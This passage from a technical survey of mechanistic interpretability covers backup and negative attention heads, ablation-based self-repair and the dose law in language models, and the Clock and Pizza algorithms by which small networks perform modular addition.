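Erramilli's measurements show that the negative heads can mask much of the effect of removing the name movers. Averaged over eight sentence forms, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.30 with the negative heads in place, but by 2.13 with the negative heads already removed. Removing the negative heads alone raised the logit difference by 2.27, while removing both groups raised it by 0.14. The interaction between the two groups is 1.83, larger than that between name movers and backups. It is also the larger of the two under zero ablation.

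Both interactions are positive, although the backups promote the same answer as the name movers and the negative heads oppose it. A positive interaction therefore does not prove that two groups are interchangeable. To tell the cases apart, researchers also need to know whether each group raises or lowers the answer's score. Checking this may also change the usual picture of the backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the heads described as backups here were opposing the name movers all along.

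### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and repeating their search by hand. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, turns this into a score. For a candidate head $u$ and a group $S$ of main heads, the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

where $E(u)$ is the size of the change in the logits when a researcher removes $u$ from the intact model, and $E(u \mid S \text{ removed})$ is the size of that change when $S$ is already gone. The size is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. A shift that affects all tokens equally counts for nothing. The calculation does not use the right answer.

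The subtraction removes the importance that a head already had in the intact model.

#### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues' proof that intact-model scores can miss a backup uses a model with two candidate heads, $b$ and $n$. Both have an activity of 1. Let $q$ be 1 while the main heads are present and 0 once a researcher removes them. The strength of the answer in the logits is

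$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

where $a_b$ is the activity of $b$. Head $n$ does not appear in the formula because it does nothing.

In the intact model $q = 1$, so the strength is 1 regardless of $b$. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $1-q = 0$. Head $n$ has the same activity, and its gradient and ablation effect are also zero. Any score that uses only a head's activity, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate $b$ and $n$ equally.

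After the main heads are removed, $q = 0$ and the strength equals $a_b$. Removing head $b$ then reduces the strength from 1 to 0, while removing $n$ still has no effect. This is the OR gate again, with the main heads as one input and $b$ as the other.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a head's logit effect contains all its interactions with the group. With three name movers, a candidate head has three interactions with single name movers, three with pairs of them and one with all three. The method measures the sum of these seven interactions without calculating them separately. Using only the interactions with single name movers took about twice as many model evaluations and gave slightly worse results.

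#### How well it finds the known backups

In GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backup heads from the other heads. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. The best attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after the removal. A gradient method that made the same comparison scored 0.938.

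The proof applies to perfectly dormant backups, and the real ones are not perfectly dormant. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the strength of their output correlates with that of the name movers in the intact model, which gave 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, because the ranking compares each head with the known name movers instead of scoring it on its own. But the intact model does contain much more evidence about the backups than 0.665 suggests.

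Despite the method's score of 0.941, only four of its eight highest-ranked heads are known backups. The other four may be mistakes, though some may be real backups that the original cutoff excluded. Gong and colleagues tested this possibility with a second list of five dormant heads, which they selected by the heads' attention and copying behaviour, without removing anything. The method scored 0.983 on that list, which includes three of the original eight.

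The top-ranked heads contribute to the recovery. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the top eight at the outputs they had in the intact model, which prevented them from responding to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads, which varied widely.

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups also made it more complete. Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness as the gap between the circuit's loss and the full model's loss after removing the name movers from both. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the known backups instead gave a gap of 0.30, and adding random heads gave 0.50. The version that measured effects only after the removal produced a smaller gap, 0.18, despite being much worse at identifying the known backups. A small gap is therefore weak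 evidence that a circuit contains the right heads. This measure also tests only one removal, whereas the original completeness criterion covers every subset of the circuit.

#### Tests on other tasks and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used less direct tests elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, they tested four groups of main heads with three kinds of prompt each. In 11 of the 12 cases, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the recovery, but the correlation averaged only 0.12.

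The researchers also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which relies on induction heads. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads and ten more heads that the method selected. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four and ten random heads. On average it did 6.7 times as much damage, or about 3.6 times as much excluding one model with an exceptionally large effect.

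However, a gradient method that examined only the intact models averaged 6.9. These tests are evidence that the selected heads matter in other models, but not that conditional co-ablation finds them better than existing methods do. The tests also did not involve name completion.

#### What a researcher has to know already

Conditional co-ablation needs the group of main heads in advance, and its results depend heavily on which group is chosen. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in the size of their effect on the output. When the 16 closest matches were used in place of the name movers, the method scored about 0.40 on the known backups, which is worse than guessing. So damaging the model by a similar amount is not enough for the method to find the backups.

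Leaving name movers out of the group is less of a problem than including unrelated heads. With only one of the three name movers, the method still scored 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

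## Do other parts react when one is removed?

When an ablation does less damage than expected, later components have often changed what they contribute, which researchers call self-repair. A backup component may become active once the usual one is removed, or a later component that had been counteracting the usual one may stop doing so.

A single ablation may not show whether a spare component started contributing or a later component stopped opposing the head. Suppose that a head adds 3 to the logit difference. In one network, a spare component later in the network adds nothing at first and 2 after a researcher removes the head, so the total falls from 3 to 2. In another, a later component subtracts 2 at first and nothing after the removal, so the total falls from 1 to 0. In both networks, the removal lowers the total by 1 instead of 3, and the later component's contribution rises by 2.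 However, only the first network still favours the right answer after the removal.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect. They studied a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last word with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original answer.

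In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add much more to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering that logit, and they now lowered it less. Layer 20 seems to have acted as a backup, while the MLP layers seem to have compensated by reducing their existing suppression of the answer.

Compensation was strongest after ablations in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, its direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit less than they had before the ablation. After ablations of earlier layers, attention layers played a larger part.

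Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might produce backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

They also give a toy model of the two explanations. An early component has the value $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$ to it:

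$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

There are two simple ways to make the output $y$ immune to the removal of $x$:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

Whether or not a researcher sets $x$ to zero, $y$ is 0 with erasure and $u$ with self-repair in this narrow sense. The two functions differ more clearly at intermediate values of $x$. If $x$ falls to half of $u$, the erasing component moves halfway from $-u$ to 0, while the self-repairing one has already jumped to its full value. An ordinary ablation doesn't reveal this difference because it doesn't test those intermediate values.

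### Self-repair in ordinary text

Ablating whole layers on factual prompts is a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

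Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete, so removing them still did some damage. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

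#### Normalisation

Some of the repair does not come from any component. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is the scaling factor $\sigma$, by which the model divides the residual stream before it calculates the logits. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream's vector shorter and $\sigma$ smaller. Dividing by a smaller number then raises the contributions of everything that remains. If $\sigma'$ is the factor after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, a last-layer ablation changes the logit by

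$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE$$

A small change in $\sigma$ can matter a lot because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 to it. If removing the head raises $\sigma/\sigma'$ to 1.02, the logit gains 0.30 from the rescaling and loses 0.51 from the head's removal. The net loss is 0.21, so more than half of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, even though no other component reacted.

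The type of ablation affects how often the scaling factor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda report that, across many layers, normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the figure as up to around 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a network repaired half of a head's effect, 30% of the effect would be 60% of the repair. They treat the number as a rough indication because ratios of this kind often take extreme values.

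#### Anti-erasure

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier component. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They call the lost subtraction anti-erasure, a weaker version of the erasure in McGrath and colleagues' toy model.

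A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the researchers ablated one attention head in a late layer and ranked the neurons of the final MLP layer by how much each compensated. In over 40% of cases, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

Different neurons compensate on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The MLP layer as a whole usually supported the right token, even though its top compensating neuron usually opposed that token, so measuring only the layer's total would hide the opposition. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that these changes largely cancel out.

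#### Several components able to do the same job

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a version of the spare-part explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer's input serves as a guess at the next token, and the layer's update tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing when a later head receives the stream, so the later head can do the job instead.

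The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this description, since they also copy names in ordinary text. They start copying names in the name-completion task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. So they may be ordinary name-copying heads that happen to come later in the network. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head that contributes less when its own output is added to its input, as if the job were already done. But the hypothesis doesn't cover induction heads or previous-token heads, which did not seem to show self-repair, perhaps because their jobs are too basic or too complex for several layers to share.

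### Removing a signal in steps

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their account, the components that seem to repair the damage were already opposing the removed signal, and ablation releases this opposition. They tested this by changing a signal in steps instead of removing it all at once.

One study tested four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, as measured by swapping their values between the partners. The study calls these neurons the core.

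#### The dose

Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on a statement and $a'$ its value on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a+a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a'-a$. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0 it has the same value for both statements and carries no information about which is true. At −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner.

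Any ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full swap. On the false statement it gives a dose of +1.5, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal. Zero ablation therefore doesn't remove the signal in either case.

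Mean ablation gives a dose closer to 0 on average, but not for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of head 9.6 gave doses above +1 or below −1 for 40% of the sentence pairs. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 or −1 in this task, depending on whether the replacement value comes from a statement of the same kind. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, though Ahmad and colleagues did not test it on ordinary text.

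#### The dose law

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. Most of these components were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of heads and MLP layers. They replaced the component's value with the one it has on the partner statement when the core is at the same dose. The component's contribution $E$ is the resulting drop in the margin for the right verdict. A negative contribution means the component works against the right verdict.

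They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes less as the core's signal grows, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If $\gamma$ is positive, the component passes the signal on, and they call it a relay.

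If a part's output changes linearly as the signal weakens, that is evidence against it being a backup that turns on only when the core fails. Such a backup would stay at its resting value until the signal fell to some threshold, then rise. A part that acts as a counterweight to the core would change as soon as the signal weakened a little.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each of the 81 components that could receive the core's signal, using doses of 1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They then ran new tests at ½ and −½. In the four models, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements.

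The model's weights also partly predict the slopes. Components that read from the residual stream in directions closer to the one the core writes tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). However, this alignment doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicted the size of the component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

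#### One counterweight in numbers

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B raises the score of words like "false". In the intact model it does this more on true statements than on false ones, which works against the right verdict in both cases. Its fitted line is

$$E(\lambda) = -0.393 - 0.398\lambda$$

The table compares this line with the measured contributions, averaged over true and false statements. Doses below −1 push the core beyond its normal value for the partner statement.

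| Dose | Contribution on the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact model) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 (partner's value) | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.16 |
| −5 | +1.60 | +1.62 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.59 |

At a dose of 0, the line gives a contribution of −0.39. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might call that repair, but the contribution would still count against the right verdict, only less strongly. If the neuron acted as a switch, its contribution might have stayed near −0.76 at a dose of ½, where the line gives −0.59. The new measurements at ½ and −½ differed from the line by at most 2.1% of the neuron's range.

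Beyond −1 the line no longer works. The contribution first rises faster than predicted and then levels off at about 1.6.

A counterweight can also support the right answer. One direction in the output of a Mistral attention head, with a constant of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and 0.30 when the core carries no signal. It could equally be called a partly active backup, because it supports the right answer more strongly without the core, so the two explanations of self-repair overlap in such cases. The difference is that a counterweight's contribution changes gradually, while that of a spare part with a switch changes only after a threshold.

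### How much of self-repair the dose law explains

The dose experiments in the four larger models cover one task, with the answer read from a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights raise or lower words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for components in general.

The tests at new doses also don't establish that the response is exactly linear, because those doses lay between the ones used for the fit. Any smooth curve through the original points might have predicted the responses there. A quadratic curve fit better than a straight line, though its curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes.

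The way Ahmad and colleagues measure contributions also hides some curvature. Suppose a component's output is $c + c^2$, where $c is the core's signed distance from its midpoint. If $c$ is $\lambda$ on one statement, it is $-\lambda$ on the partner. The squared terms cancel when the two outputs are subtracted, leaving $2\lambda$, which is linear in $\lambda$. A linear contribution therefore doesn't prove that the component itself responds linearly.

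Many counterweights switched from opposing the right verdict to supporting it at some dose, but few of the larger claims about such switches fall within the tested range. Of the 53 components for which Ahmad and colleagues compared the predicted and observed crossing points, 32 crossed zero only at doses beyond −1, where the law no longer holds for most components.

#### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

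Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on name completion in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads in their list of the published circuit come after the core and could respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127.

The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response. It receives much of the name movers' influence through 10.7, which was free to change during the experiment. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. An apparent switch or curve in a head's response can come from a component between that head and the ones being controlled.

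The result only partly supports the claim that the backups were counterweights all along. Of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed, four (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) followed the law. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too close to zero to measure reliably. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 could not respond because they run in parallel with the two name movers, in the same layer. The seven also include head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup but Wang and colleagues did not list.

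The results also depend somewhat on the method. Here, Ahmad and colleagues took each head's comparison value from the unaltered partner sentence. When they also changed the name movers in the partner sentence, as in the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately.

#### Dormant backups

Ahmad and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out components that have a slope near zero in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Such components would not fit their law. Gong and colleagues' proof concerns components of this kind, but it doesn't show that trained networks contain any. The backups found in GPT-2 small are not completely dormant, so at least some of them could plausibly respond gradually.

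The layer whose contribution grew in McGrath and colleagues' experiment could also be either a counterweight or a spare part. Compensation rose roughly in proportion to the removed layer's direct effect, as expected from a counterweight. But that pattern comes from comparing different prompts, and a spare part could also do more on prompts where the removed layer mattered more. Varying the strength of layer 18 on the same prompt would be a better test.

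#### The disagreement over normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could explain their results. Changing the scaling factor multiplies every direct contribution by the same positive number, so it cannot switch a contribution from opposing to supporting. For three strong counterweights in three of the models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1.

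This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two results are compatible. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues gave the core a different value of normal or larger size, which need not shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues agree that normalisation has a real effect when researchers delete a component, so some of the self-repair in ordinary ablation studies comes from rescaling rather than from the counterweights they propose.

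### Layers that correct each other

If opposition is present before an ablation, researchers should be able to find it in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

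In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, the vectors written by neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equal in length, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and the MLP layers seemed to do most of it.

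The models learn this correction during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger.

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output up or down in the input to the next layer. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the strength of that output, which resembles the behaviour of counterweights. When the researchers removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. A loss of opposition alone would not explain this, because the next layer would then write neither with nor against the missing output. But the researchers caution that complete removal creates states that never occur in normal use, and that a separate form of self-repair may be responsible.

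The correction is also selective, with the next layer removing some of what the earlier one wrote and reinforcing other parts. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to a small change in each direction of its input. A response of −1 cancels the change completely, and a positive response strengthens it. In the directions where the earlier layer wrote most strongly, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5.

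They suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, a layer that receives "202" as part of a longer number might produce features for several possible sizes of the number, and the next layer could remove the wrong ones. They did not test this directly.

Correction between neighbouring layers can't be the general cause of self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where researchers have studied backup heads most closely. This correction also acts mainly on the next layer, whereas in Gemma-2-9B the core neurons are in layers 28 and 33 and their strongest counterweight is in layer 38.

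Opposition to the model's answer may be even more widespread than these results suggest. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Mark Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that in 18 models the contributions against the predicted token typically total seven times those for it. The model can still predict that token because only its score relative to other tokens matters.

With this much opposition, removing a component that supports the answer could cause a lot of self-repair by also reducing the opposition. But Oskin's figure doesn't measure how much of the opposition depends on the supporting components. Rushing and Nanda point out that one earlier component can drive both a supporting component and an opposing one. Removing the supporting component would then leave the opposition in place, and there would be no self-repair.

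## How do small networks build one exact answer from several ambiguous ones?

Researchers can trace only part of what a language model computes, so it is hard to tell how its mechanisms combine. But they can write down almost the whole mechanism that a small network uses for modular addition. Modular addition works like hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count restarts after twelve. With a modulus $p$, the numbers run from 0 to $p-1$, and the answer is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $p$.

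In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p = 113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and later learned a general method that also works on nearly all the others.

### Numbers as angles

The general method places the numbers on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so sums that differ by $p$ land in the same place, as modular addition requires. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency $k$, and places the number $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/p$. For $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, the numbers go around the circle in the usual order. For $k = 2$, each number is two sevenths of a turn beyond the previous one, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1,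 5, 2, 6, 3.

The network then compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every candidate answer $c$. The cosine of the difference is 1 if the two angles match and lower otherwise. Adding the cosines for all the frequencies gives the candidate's score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

This formula, with a separate weight for each frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network.

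For example, 3 + 6 with $p = 7$ is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3. With $k = 2$ alone, the margin is the same, but the closest wrong answers are 5 and 6. Each frequency gives a low score to the other's closest wrong answers, so using both raises the margin to 1.60, more than four times the margin with either alone.

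The problem is much worse with larger moduli. With $p = 113$, a single frequency separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong one by only 0.0015. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, just short of the 113 that make a full turn. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel when added.

Nanda and colleagues' network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score 2.59. To get the same margin of 2.41 from one frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 1,500. That would take large weights, which the training procedure penalises.

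### Are the frequencies complementary or redundant?

As in the Paris example, whether the two frequencies look like an OR or an ADDER depends on what one measures. With $p = 7$, they look like an OR if one only checks whether the network's answer is right, since either frequency alone is enough. They look like an ADDER if one measures the logit difference from a fixed rival such as candidate 3, to which they contribute 0.38 and 1.22.

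The margin over the best rival gives a third result, because removing a frequency can change which rival is best. Removing either frequency lowers this margin by 1.22, and removing both lowers it by 1.60. The interaction is 1.60 − 1.22 − 1.22, or about −0.8, which is negative, as it is for an AND. If noise in the network's scores can overwhelm the 0.38 margin left with one frequency but not the full margin of 1.60, the network needs both frequencies to answer reliably.

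### What happened when researchers removed frequencies

Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from their network's logits and measured the loss, the average negative log probability of the right answer. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise.

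They conclude that all five frequencies are necessary. But the intact network's loss was only $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998% for the right answer. The loss could rise a thousandfold and that probability would still be above 99.9%. In the version with equal weights, removing frequency 52 lowers the margin from 2.41 to 0.76, but the answer is still right. The rise in loss therefore shows that each frequency contributes to the margin, but not that the network needs each one to answer correctly.

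Removing all the key frequencies ruins the answers. Nanda and colleagues found three or four key frequencies in each of four more networks, which differed only in their random starting point. The frequencies varied from network to network. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with 4.7 for random guessing.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured accuracy after similar ablations. They trained networks without attention on addition with $p = 31$, for which there are 15 distinct frequencies, and filtered frequencies out of the input weights. The results are averages over five networks, on pairs that the networks had not seen in training:

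| Strongest frequencies | Accuracy with only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 83% |
| 4 | 57% | 44% |
| 6 | 86% | 19% |
| 8 | 97% | 6% |

Removing the two strongest frequencies lowers accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and removing the next two as well lowers it by another 39. The second pair is weaker in the weights, yet removing it does more damage once the first pair is gone, as expected if the frequencies partly compensate for each other. But no small group of frequencies is enough on its own, since the two strongest alone produce the correct answer to fewer than a quarter of the questions.

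Individual neurons also give partial answers. For 433 of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network, one frequency per neuron explains most of the activity. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the neurons of such networks as biased voters. Each favours certain candidates because of its frequency and its phase (where its wave peaks), and the total is accurate because the biases differ. However, some error remains even with a full spread of frequencies and phases, because the candidates $2a$ and $2b$ still get extra score.

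### Clock and Pizza

The formula for the scores leaves open how a network gets from the angles of $a$ and $b$ to the angle of their sum. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argue that networks do this in at least two ways. They call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock algorithm. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/p$, it has three steps at each frequency:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, which gives each number two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle.
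2. Multiply the coordinates to get those of the added angle. For the cosine, the rule is $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. Compare the result with each candidate, which gives the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

The second step requires multiplication. An attention head can provide this, because it multiplies the information it moves by a weight that also depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with $p = 59$ in which every head always gives the same weight to both numbers, so attention can't multiply them. This network still learned the task, using what they call the Pizza algorithm:

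1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. It lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is $w(a+b)/2$.
3. Double this angle to get $w(a+b)$. The MLP layer can do this approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.
4. Compare the result with each candidate.

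All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. The score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, where all the slices meet. It is close to zero if the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

The numbers 3 and 6 are such a pair when $p = 7$ and $k = 1$. The factor is only 0.22, which reduces the margin from 0.38 to 0.08. At $k = 2$ the same numbers are close together and the factor is 0.90. With both frequencies the margin is 0.76, about half of what the Clock algorithm achieves. Using several frequencies therefore helps a Pizza network in two ways, because each frequency has different near-rivals and is weak on different pairs of inputs.

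Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so the same small change to the representation of $a$ or $b$ should have the same effect on a score. These effects were 99% similar in the network with constant attention and 33% similar in an ordinary transformer. The second test measured how much of the variation in the right answer's logit remains among pairs with the same difference $a-b$. This was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 in the ordinary transformer, so $a-b$ mattered much more in the constant-attention network.

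### Several copies in one network

Zhong and colleagues tested what each circle contributes by keeping some of the circles in the number representations and deleting the rest. With one circle, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. They conclude that the network runs several imperfect copies of one algorithm in parallel and that these copies correct each other's errors.

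The Pizza network also had three weaker circles, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, so numbers on opposite sides of the main circle are close together on the accompanying one. These weaker circles reached only 16.7% accuracy alone and played little part in the final answers, although they seem suited to exactly the pairs on which the main circles fail. The researchers suspect that the weaker circles formed early in training and that the network later stopped relying on them.

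In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give the doubled frequency a larger role. They studied how the MLP layer of a Pizza network doubles the angle, and found that each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The total area is the score the algorithm needs. Yet the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the network's final logits, while the Pizza formula explains 86%.

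The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

which has the same form as the output of an accompanying pizza. If the numbers lie on opposite sides of the main circle, $\cos w(a-b)$ is about −1, and the term raises the right answer's score just where the main score is weak. If the numbers are close together, the term lowers the right answer's score, but the main score is then strong enough to tolerate this. The same signal is therefore a supporting mechanism on some inputs and an opposing one on others. The total depends less on the difference between the numbers, as in the Clock algorithm.

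The evidence for a Clock and a Pizza in the same network is weaker than the evidence for several Pizzas. When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention, some networks scored between the two types on their tests. They suggest that some circles in these networks might follow the Clock algorithm and others the Pizza algorithm, but the intermediate scores don't prove it.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

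Two papers from 2025 argue that Clock and Pizza networks do essentially the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares both with the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by several factors determine the number, provided that no two factors share a divisor greater than 1 and the number is smaller than the product of the factors.

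Suppose a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It could be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Suppose it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. That remainder alone would allow 4, 9 or 14. Each remainder is ambiguous on its own, but only 14 fits both.

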